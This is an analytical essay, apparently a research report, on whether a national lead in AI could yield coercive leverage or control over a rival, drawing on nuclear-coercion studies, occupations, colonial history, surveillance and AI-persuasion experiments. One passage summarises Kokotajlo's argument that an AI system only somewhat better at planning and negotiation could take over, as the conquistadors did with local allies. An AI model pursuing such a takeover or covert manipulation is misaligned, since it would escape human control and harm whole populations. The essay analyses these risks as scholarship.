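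Sechser and Fuhrmann give three reasons why nuclear weapons don't make a state's demands more likely to succeed. The weapons can destroy a disputed city but can't seize it intact. A state that used them for gain would face severe political consequences. And a challenger's survival is seldom at stake, so the target doubts that it would accept those consequences. They also looked for signs that nuclear states had chosen harder disputes, which might hide a real advantage, but only 51 per cent of nuclear challengers' demands concerned territory or leadership, compared with 72 per cent for other challengers.

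Other researchers have reached the opposite conclusion. *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* (Kroenig 2013) studied crises in which both sides had nuclear weapons and found that the side with the larger arsenal was more likely to win. Kroenig argues that this side would suffer less in a nuclear war and can therefore take greater risks. *Winning with the Bomb* (Beardsley and Asal 2009) covered crises with at least one nuclear state and found that a state with a nuclear monopoly was more likely to win, but that the advantage shrank or disappeared when both sides had nuclear weapons.

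Kroenig's result is fragile. *Survivability not Superiority*, a draft critique by Higgins, Huff and Strezhnev (2013), found that a coding error had made it look more certain than it was. His data list each of 26 contests twice, once from each side, and the error grouped these 52 entries wrongly. In the original analysis, a relationship this strong would have appeared by chance only 0.3 per cent of the time if superiority had no effect. Correcting the error and allowing for the small sample raised that figure to 7.2 per cent, above the usual 5 per cent threshold.

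Higgins and colleagues also questioned some of Kroenig's cases. He included France in the Berlin crisis of 1961, although his own data listed it as having no nuclear weapons at the time. They found that a secure second-strike capability was the factor most consistently associated with winning. They warn against drawing firm conclusions from so few crises, but their result suggests that a nuclear state gains more from being able to retaliate than from having the larger arsenal.

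In a review symposium for H-Diplo/ISSF, Charles Glaser argues on theoretical grounds that Kroenig's later work fails to overturn the established case against the value of superiority when each side can already destroy the other.

### Three definitions of winning

The studies disagree partly because they count different events. Kroenig, like Beardsley and Asal, used the International Crisis Behavior dataset, which records who won a crisis, whether by threats or by fighting. It therefore treats the Gulf War of 1991 as an American victory, although the ultimatum to Iraq had failed. About 85 per cent of the dataset's entries contain no coercive threat. One of Kroenig's cases is an American victory over the Soviet Union in the Congo in 1964. American planes had carried Belgian troops there to rescue hostages, and Moscow only denounced the operation.

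Both results could therefore be true. Suppose a nuclear state makes ten demands. Two targets give in, and it takes what it wants from four others by force. It has won six of the ten crises, but only two of its threats have worked, so it would look more powerful in a study of crisis victories than in a study of threats.

Kroenig rejects Sechser's data for a different reason. In some of the statistical models, weaker states seem better at coercion than stronger ones, which he takes as proof that the coding is flawed. But bargaining theory doesn't predict that stronger states' threats will succeed more often. As Duck of Minerva observes, this defence of the data also weakens Sechser and Fuhrmann's own conclusion, because nuclear states may have made larger demands.

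A more basic problem is that most cases in all three studies involve nuclear states but no nuclear threats. In *Compelling with the Bomb*, a 2024 working paper, Alexander Downes and Charles Glaser looked for cases in which a state demanded a change and threatened, openly or by its actions, to use a nuclear weapon. They found such threats in only 12 per cent of Sechser and Fuhrmann's nuclear cases, 17 per cent of Kroenig's and 6 per cent of Beardsley and Asal's. Their own list has just ten threats since 1945, and they count three as successes.

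| Study | Cases | What counts as success | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sechser and Fuhrmann | 242 pairs with an explicit threat of force, 49 with a nuclear challenger | Full compliance without the use of force | 20% for nuclear challengers, 32% for others |
| Kroenig | 26 contests between nuclear states | Victory in the crisis, by any means | Larger arsenal wins more often |
| Beardsley and Asal | 79 pairs with at least one nuclear state | Prevailing in the crisis | Monopoly helps; the advantage fades if both are nuclear |
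| Downes and Glaser | 10 nuclear threats | The target does what the challenger demanded, at least partly because of the threat | 3 successes |

There are so few cases that reclassifying one changes the success rate by ten percentage points. In 1956, for example, the Soviet Union demanded that Britain and France stop their attack on Egypt and hinted at a rocket attack. The two countries withdrew, so Sechser and Fuhrmann's data record a success. Downes and Glaser count the threat as a failure because most historians think American economic pressure caused the withdrawal. If they had counted it as a success, their rate would be 40 per cent.

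*How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019), by Mark Bell and Julia Macdonald, offers another reason for the conflicting results. It argues that nuclear crises don't all work in the same way, so a study's results depend on which crises it includes.

### When nuclear threats have worked

Downes and Glaser explain their results by whether the target expected a nuclear threat. Usually the target knows about the challenger's weapons from the start, so only determined targets stay in the crisis. Arsenal size then no longer predicts who will win, and the outcome depends on what each side learns about the other's resolve.

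The Soviet confrontation with China in 1969 is their main example. In March Chinese troops killed about 30 Soviet soldiers on a disputed river island, although the Soviet Union had a far larger nuclear arsenal. Moscow wanted China to resume talks about the border. In June its bombers practised attacks on models of Chinese nuclear sites, with no result. In August its diplomats asked other governments how they would react to a real attack. The director of the CIA told reporters about these inquiries, and China's leaders began to evacuate large cities. In October they agreed to talks without preconditions.

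Sechser and Fuhrmann call this a "feeble" success, because China then conceded almost nothing about the border. Downes and Glaser reply that Moscow had used nuclear threats only to get the talks started. On either reading, the Soviet Union got China to meet, but only after coming close to a nuclear attack.

A large nuclear advantage can change a target's decision when the threat comes as a surprise, because the target hasn't yet taken the weapons into account. Japan didn't know the atomic bomb existed until the United States destroyed Hiroshima, and it surrendered nine days later. Historians disagree about how much the bombs contributed, since the Soviet Union also attacked Japanese forces during those days. In 1962 Khrushchev expected to have missiles working in Cuba before the Americans noticed, so Kennedy's response surprised him too. Khrushchev withdrew the missiles, but in return Kennedy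 promised not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey.

Downes and Glaser count two successes among the four surprise threats and one among the other six. These numbers are too small to confirm the theory, and the Japanese case is unusual because the United States had already used the weapon and was winning the war. The published version of their argument, *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats* (2026), relies on the same distinction between threats that targets could foresee and those that surprised them.

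### Where an AI lead could achieve more

Two of Sechser and Fuhrmann's three reasons apply less to AI than to nuclear weapons. A state could use AI for limited attacks, such as shutting down one port for a day or directing drones to capture territory without destroying it. These attacks would kill far fewer people than an atomic bomb, so a government would face weaker moral and political limits on ordering them. An AI leader might therefore make demands that Truman never made. The third reason, that the target may care more about the issue than the leader does, would still apply.

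AI also keeps improving, so a leader might surprise its rival repeatedly with new abilities. The United States could surprise Japan with the atomic bomb only once, and every later target knew that such weapons existed. By Downes and Glaser's reasoning, repeated surprises would make the AI leader's threats more likely to succeed. But a rival that knew it was behind would come to expect surprises, even if it couldn't predict them. It could then make concessions before a crisis began, or enter a crisis only if it was ready to endure a great deal.

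The atomic bomb did not raise American living standards, whereas AI could raise output and give the leader more to offer other states. The years of nuclear monopoly still provide some evidence about how much influence wealth brings, because the United States was by far the world's largest economy when the war ended. Its Marshall Plan gave Western Europe about $13 billion from 1948 and greatly increased American influence there. The Soviet Union refused to take part and made Czechoslovakia withdraw its acceptance. Wealth strengthened America's ties with its partners, much as AI chips have done in the Emirates, but did not win over the Soviet Union.

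### Where it could achieve less

An AI lead is much harder to demonstrate than the power of the atomic bomb, which everyone could see at Hiroshima. Analysts can't agree on the size of the current AI lead, even with published test results. Rivals might not notice some advances, such as better analysis of intelligence the leader already collects.

Bombs are easier to count than AI capabilities, but the Soviet Union still had only rough information about the American stockpile, and the B-29s in Britain looked more dangerous than they were. An AI leader could bluff in a similar way. Its rival would find this even harder to check, because copies of a model take up no visible space and the same data centre can run a customer service program or plan an attack.

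The rival would also start from a stronger position than Stalin did. The Soviet Union had no atomic bombs during the monopoly, whereas China has capable AI models and a nuclear arsenal. The atomic monopoly lasted four years, seven times as long as China's average lag in AI models since 2023. A lead of a few months would be comparable only if there were an intelligence explosion of the kind Aschenbrenner expects, and the leader would then have much less time than Truman had to decide what to demand.

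## From military victory to political control

If a rival refuses the leader's demands, the leader can try to take what it wants by force. Suppose the leader wins the war and somehow disables the rival's nuclear weapons. It can then destroy anything it can find, but much of what it wanted depends on how millions of people behave after the fighting stops.

### What an occupier needs from the occupied

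An army that knows where a power station is can destroy it, but an occupier that wants to keep the station running needs engineers who come to work, clerks who collect payment and police who catch thieves and saboteurs. The occupier also has to find out who is working against it, and it needs most other people to obey without a soldier watching them.

Conquerors have usually recruited helpers from the conquered population. In mid-1942 Germany had only about 3,000 of its own police in occupied France and relied on roughly 100,000 French police. Peter Liberman argues in *Does Conquest Pay?* (1996) that a ruthless conqueror can extract a great deal from a modern industrial economy. One of his main cases is the German occupation of Western Europe. Modern populations can therefore be ruled, but the Germans depended on officials who kept doing their jobs. Allied armies ended the occupation after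 four years, so nobody knows how long that cooperation would have lasted.

### How often the strong lose

Strong states have also failed to control much weaker opponents. Andrew Mack's *Why Big Nations Lose Small Wars* (1975) explains the French defeat in Algeria and the American defeat in Vietnam by the difference in what each side had at stake. The great power's survival was not in danger, so the war competed with its other goals for money, soldiers and political support. If victory didn't come quickly, opposition grew at home.

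In *How the Weak Win Wars*, Arreguín-Toft (2001) examined conflicts since 1800 in which one side had about ten times the military power of the other. The French Ministry of Defence's *How the Weak Win Wars* (2013), a summary of his later book, gives the results by half-century.

| Period | Conflicts | Stronger side won | Weaker side won |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1800–1849 | 34 | 88.2% | 11.8% |
| 1850–1899 | 78 | 79.5% | 20.5% |
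| 1900–1949 | 43 | 65.1% | 34.9% |
| 1950–1999 | 43 | 48.8% | 51.2% |

Arreguín-Toft attributes the change to strategy. A strong army that seeks to destroy the enemy's forces usually wins if the enemy stands and fights. If the enemy uses guerrilla tactics instead, the war drags on and the stronger side may tire of it. After 1945, more weak opponents chose to fight this way.

Lyall and Wilson (2009), in *Rage Against the Machines*, object that his list mixes guerrilla wars with conventional ones. They collected 286 insurgencies between 1800 and 2005, each with at least 1,000 battle deaths, and found a similar decline. Great powers defeated insurgents in 81 per cent of cases before the First World War and 40 per cent afterwards. For other states the rate fell from 80 to 33 per cent. Lyall and Wilson did not count a government as the winner if it had to grant any political concession, so many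 of the later cases were compromises rather than outright defeats.

Their explanation is that armies replaced men with machines. Nineteenth-century soldiers took food and fodder from the places they fought in, often brutally, and this taught them who held power locally and who had quarrelled with whom. They could then punish and reward the right people. A modern army brings its fuel, spare parts and food from home, lives on large bases and drives past the villages it is supposed to control. When it can't tell insurgents from civilians, it harms both, and people who had stayed neutral may join the insurgents for protection.

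Lyall and Wilson tested this by dividing armies since 1918 into four groups by the number of soldiers per armoured vehicle. Being in the most mechanised group rather than the least was associated with a 50 per cent lower probability of victory, though the margin of error runs from 7 to 89 per cent. Foreign occupiers were 59 per cent less likely to win than governments fighting at home. A standard index of national power, which includes population, industry and military spending, was associated with victory before 1918 but not afterwards.

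The decline in victories over insurgents is well established, but the role of machines in it is less certain. Many other things changed after the First World War, including the spread of nationalism and foreign aid to rebels, and statistics can't fully separate their effects from those of mechanisation. *Rage and the Machines* (Mehrl, 2023) found that mechanisation was unrelated to the number of civilians killed between 1989 and 2016. If mechanised armies were much worse at telling insurgents from civilians, we might expect them to kill more civilians, unless their greater fighting power made up for it in some other way.

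### Vietnam and Afghanistan

The United States had more than 500,000 troops in Vietnam at the war's height. According to studies that Lyall and Wilson cite, villages protected by marines on foot were more politically reliable than similar villages protected by mechanised army units, because the marines were always there. American combat troops left in 1973. North Vietnam conquered the South in 1975 with a conventional invasion, so the war was not simply a victory of guerrillas over a modern army. But the South Vietnamese state the Americans had spent years building could not survive without them.

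Military victory came much faster in Afghanistan, where American aircraft and small teams of special forces helped Afghan militias overthrow the Taliban in about two months in late 2001. Arreguín-Toft's 2005 book treats the war as an American victory won in a few months. A later review in Small Wars Journal pointed out that American troops were still fighting there around 2010, with no end in sight. The United States eventually spent about $145 billion on reconstruction, according to its own inspector general, but the Taliban retook Kabul in August 2021, before the last American soldiers had left.

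The war can therefore count as a success or a failure depending on when one looks and what the aim was. The Taliban government had almost no air defences, and no plausible improvement in weapons would have made it fall much faster. But the Americans lacked an Afghan government that enough Afghans would fight for.

Mack's argument may apply less to a state leading in AI that feared for its survival and could fight with machines instead of soldiers. But a state that keeps fighting can still fail to build a working government.

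### Governments installed from outside

Alexander Downes and Jonathan Monten studied 70 cases in the twentieth century in which one state overthrew another's government. In *Forced to Be Free?* (2013) they found that replacing a leader did little to bring democracy, and that holding elections or reforming institutions helped only in countries that were already fairly rich, had a fairly homogeneous population, and had some experience of representative government.

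Germany and Japan met all these conditions in 1945. Both were industrial societies with experienced civil servants, and both had held competitive elections before their dictatorships. In Japan the emperor told his subjects to accept defeat, and the American general Douglas MacArthur governed through the existing ministries. He had about 350,000 troops for more than 70 million people, roughly five for every 1,000. In *America's Role in Nation-Building* (2003), James Dobbins and colleagues at RAND counted no American combat deaths in either country after the surrender.

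These occupations are the best evidence that a victor can remake even a great power. The Americans also gave both countries food and money, protected them from the Soviet Union and let them govern themselves again, Japan in 1952 and West Germany, with some reservations, in 1955. David Edelstein argues in *Occupational Hazards* (2008) that people accept an occupation more readily if they fear another power even more. If an AI leader had defeated its only serious rival, the rival's people would have no such third power to fear.

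By Downes and Monten's criteria, China would be a mixed case. It is much richer than Afghanistan, and over 90 per cent of its people are Han Chinese, but it has very little experience of representative government. The state leading in AI might not care about democracy, however, and might want only a Chinese government that accepted limits on its AI. Downes and Lindsey O'Rourke found in 2016 that installing a government in another state seldom improves relations between the two. The new ruler may provoke a revolt if he does what the foreign state wants, and may soon defy that state if he listens to his own people. Even a democratic China might want advanced AI as much as the present one does.

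### The colonial record

European colonial rule is the strongest evidence that a technological lead can become lasting political control. Europeans and their descendants controlled 35 per cent of the world's land in 1800 and 84 per cent in 1914, according to the historian Daniel Headrick's *The Tools of Empire* (1981). In between, they acquired steamships, quinine, railways and much better guns. At Omdurman in Sudan in 1898, British and Egyptian forces with machine guns killed about 11,000 men and lost 48.

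One of these successes was against China in the First Opium War. British steamships could travel up rivers where sailing ships had struggled, and by 1842 they threatened the canal that carried grain to Beijing. The Chinese government then signed a treaty that gave Britain Hong Kong, opened five ports and promised a large payment. Britain had used a lead in technology to force terms on a great power without governing it. The emperor kept his throne, and Britain fought a second war from 1856 to 1860 to extend the treaty's limited terms.

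Earlier the same year, Britain lost almost an entire army in Afghanistan. About 4,500 soldiers and 12,000 civilians left Kabul in January 1842, and nearly all died or were captured in the mountain passes. Headrick uses such contrasts in *Power over Peoples* (2010) to argue that technology gives power over particular environments; steamships were useless in the Hindu Kush. In West Africa, disease kept Europeans near the coast until they learned to use quinine against malaria. Early in the nineteenth century, nearly half the British soldiers stationed in Sierra Leone died each year.

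Opponents could also adopt the new technology. The Mapuche in Chile and the Comanche in North America learned to fight on horseback and held off settlers for generations. Ethiopia bought modern rifles and defeated an Italian army at Adwa in 1896. China today is far better able to copy or counter a rival's technology than any of these peoples were.

The political scientist J. C. Sharman doubts that technology explains early European expansion at all. He argues in *Empires of the Weak* (2019) that between about 1500 and 1800 Europeans had no general military advantage over the large states of Asia and Africa. They sent small forces, often belonging to private companies, which didn't fight like the large drilled armies of Europe. In the Americas they benefited from disease and local allies. In Asia they mostly took trading posts and sea routes that land-based empires didn't much want, and deferred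 to those empires on land. When a strong opponent resisted, Europeans often lost, as the Dutch did in Taiwan in 1662.

Kokotajlo, a forecaster of AI development, looked at the same period in a 2020 blog post and reached a more alarming conclusion. He asked whether an AI system could take over the world without godlike powers, but his examples are also relevant to a state with an AI lead.

| Conqueror | European force | What else helped | Result |
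|---|---|---|---|
| Hernán Cortés, Mexico, 1519–21 | About 500 men at first, about 1,000 at the end | 80,000 to 200,000 local warriors; smallpox | Fall of the Aztec empire |
| Francisco Pizarro, Peru, from 1532 | 168 men | A civil war, an epidemic and a captured emperor | Control of the Inca empire, complete by 1572 |
| Afonso de Albuquerque, Indian Ocean, 1506–13 | Usually about 1,000 men | Better ships; local allies | Control of strategic ports |

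Kokotajlo argues that the conquerors' technology was better but not overwhelmingly so, and that their skill at diplomacy made up the difference. They worked out which groups resented their rulers, whom they could betray and when. He suspects they owed this skill to experience, since Europeans, unlike their victims, had done this before. If so, an AI that was only somewhat better than its opponents at planning and negotiating might achieve a great deal.

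Readers objected that disease was the main cause of the conquests in the Americas. Kokotajlo replied that smallpox reached Mexico after Cortés had already taken the Aztec emperor hostage, that it killed Cortés's allies too, and that it played no part in Afonso's victories. In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he said that reading history books had not changed his overall opinion. His reply about Mexico is reasonable, but the epidemic still hit the Aztec capital before the final assault, and nobody can say whether Cortés would have won without it.

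Kokotajlo and Sharman agree that the conquerors depended heavily on local allies. At the final assault on the Aztec capital, allied warriors outnumbered the Spaniards by at least 80 to one. The Spanish then broke their treaties with these allies and ruled over them too. European rule could spread widely because, with local help, it needed few Europeans. In British India around 1900, about 1,000 senior civil servants, most of them British, governed some 300 million people with the help of Indian soldiers, police and clerks.

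An AI leader might find allies of this kind in a divided country. Finding them would be harder in a country whose rulers had long prevented rival groups from organising, as the Chinese Communist Party has. The Spanish conquest also took forty years, from Pizarro's arrival to the end of Inca resistance, so an AI leader with a lead of a few years would have to establish control that lasted after the lead ended.

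Colonial rule ended across most of Asia and Africa between 1945 and 1975, although the imperial powers were still far ahead in technology. Their subjects had become better organised and could get weapons and support from abroad, which made ruling them too expensive. So a large technological lead can give a state control for generations, but the state can lose that control even while it keeps the lead.

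### Could machines replace the people who govern?

In all these precedents, only people could police, inform and administer. AI might remove that limit. The American military's 2006 counterinsurgency manual suggests at least 20 soldiers or police for every 1,000 inhabitants. In China, with 1.4 billion people, that would mean 28 million, about 20 times the number of Americans on active military duty. If a robot could do a soldier's work and cost $20,000, 28 million of them would cost $560 billion, less than the United States spends on defence in a year. The manual's ratio is only a rule of thumb, and no such robot exists, but the calculation shows how cheap machines could make it affordable to occupy a country that would be impossible to occupy with people alone.

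AI would also change the problem Lyall and Wilson describe. A tank crew learns little about the village it drives through, but an AI system could read every message the villagers sent and track their faces from camera to camera. An army with very few soldiers could then know more about the population than any nineteenth-century garrison did.

China provides the best evidence that this sort of technology works. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman compared local protests with police purchases of facial-recognition systems. Police bought more of these systems after unrest. To test whether the systems reduced protests, the researchers used the fact that protests are more common in good weather. In places that had already bought more of the technology, good weather led to fewer protests than it did elsewhere.

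This evidence comes from a government that already had an enormous police force, a ruling party present in every neighbourhood and control of the telephone network. In Xinjiang, where surveillance is heaviest, the authorities advertised about 100,000 security jobs in the year to mid-2017, according to the researchers Adrian Zenz and James Leibold. Cameras and software there supplemented people rather than replacing them. A foreign occupier would start without those people, and the retreating government might have destroyed the cameras and records.

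Surveillance of a whole population also produces many false alarms. Suppose a province has ten million adults, of whom 10,000 are insurgents, and an AI system correctly classifies 99 per cent of both groups. It will flag 9,900 insurgents but also 99,900 innocent people, so only 9 per cent of those flagged will be insurgents. An occupier that arrested everyone flagged would make enemies of the innocent people's families. If the system still caught 99 per cent of insurgents but wrongly flagged only one innocent person in 10,000, it would flag 999 innocent people, and 91 per cent of those flagged would be insurgents. AI would therefore have to be extremely accurate to tell insurgents from civilians reliably, though a system that combined many kinds of evidence might be accurate enough.

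Obedience is another advantage of machines. Rulers have always had to worry that their soldiers would refuse to shoot, and local police recruited by an occupier are even less dependable. The hardliners who tried to seize power in Moscow in August 1991 failed partly because troops would not storm the Russian parliament. Machines that followed every order would remove this check, but they would also give the resistance a new target, since anyone who hacked their software could disarm the occupier or turn its own forces against it.

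An occupier could use AI to do much of the paperwork of government, such as assessing taxes and issuing permits. The miners, nurses and electricians whose work makes a country worth ruling would be harder to replace, and they could resist by working slowly or badly. If robots could do their jobs too, the occupier would no longer need their cooperation. But it would then have little to gain from ruling them, because it could use the same robots at home.

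### Can AI win over a hostile population?

Occupation would be much easier if AI could change people's minds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested AI against people who persuade others professionally or competitively. British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes without being told whether they were talking to a human or an AI, and then rated it again.

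The best human persuaders were 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the topics and prepared for about eight hours. They moved opinions by 8.3 points, and the AI systems moved opinions by 4.6 points more. The debaters then practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place, but they still moved opinions by 4.1 points less than the AI did. Among people who had opposed the policy at the start, 48 per cent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to the groups of humans.

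AI was more persuasive than the trained debaters mainly because it wrote more. It made about 37 factual claims in each conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to the length and speed of human messages, it made about 12 and was no more persuasive than the debaters. Participants could hardly tell true claims from false ones, and both were about equally associated with persuasion. A government willing to lie would therefore lose little persuasiveness by doing so.

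AI also changed behaviour a little. Participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who had talked to the AI gave about 21 pence more than those who had talked about something else, while those who had talked to professional fundraisers gave about 7 pence more.

When the researchers asked again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Its effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. An occupier that controlled people's phones could repeat the conversation every week, but nobody has tested whether repetition would make the effect last or just make people stop listening.

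Weisiger doubts that any message, even one an AI designed well, could convince people to act against their core interests. He warns that occupied people would resist harder if they suspected AI propaganda, but he bases this on the history of nationalism, not on an experiment. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which telling people that a message came from an AI did not make it less persuasive. This is weak evidence against Weisiger, because the people in those experiments had no reason to see the AI as an enemy. The British participants had also volunteered, and they were discussing policies that few of them would have risked their lives over. People whose relatives had died in the war would probably refuse to talk to the AI.

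However, an occupier may not need people to believe it. Resistance movements must recruit members, pass on orders and agree on when to act. If AI could imitate any organiser's voice and writing, people might stop trusting messages from the resistance too. Weisiger accepts that propaganda can make people sceptical even of genuine messages. This scepticism could weaken an unpopular government, but it could also protect it.

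### Keeping a rival disarmed

A leader that only wanted to stay ahead would not have to govern its rival. It could destroy the rival's largest data centres and chip factories, watch for attempts to rebuild them, and strike again if it found any. The rival's government could still run domestic affairs, such as taxes and schools.

Iraq between 1991 and 2003 is a fairly successful example. After the Gulf War, United Nations inspectors destroyed Iraq's chemical weapons and dismantled its nuclear programme, while sanctions limited its imports and American and British aircraft patrolled much of its airspace. Saddam Hussein stayed in power, but he never rebuilt these weapons. The arrangement needed far fewer troops than the occupation that followed. But sanctions badly harmed ordinary Iraqis, and the US government was never confident that the disarmament had worked.

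Germany after the First World War shows that victors can fail to enforce the limits they impose. The Treaty of Versailles restricted the German army to 100,000 men and banned tanks and military aircraft. Germany secretly trained tank crews and pilots in the Soviet Union, Allied inspectors left in 1927, and Hitler announced rearmament in 1935. Britain and France could probably have stopped him then, but neither wanted another war. Autonomous forces might help a state that leads in AI avoid this problem, because they could keep enforcing limits on a defeated rival long after the leading state's voters had lost interest.

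AI would be harder to ban than tanks because better software reduces the number of chips a given system needs. Sytsma uses an estimate that software doubles what each chip can achieve every six months. If that continued, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take about 100 after five years. The rival would need access to the better methods, but it would still have its researchers and could study any models that other countries published. A hundred chips fit in a single room, so to find them the leader would have to watch electricity use, imports, scientists and private buildings across the whole country. This would require much of the surveillance and local help that an occupier needs.
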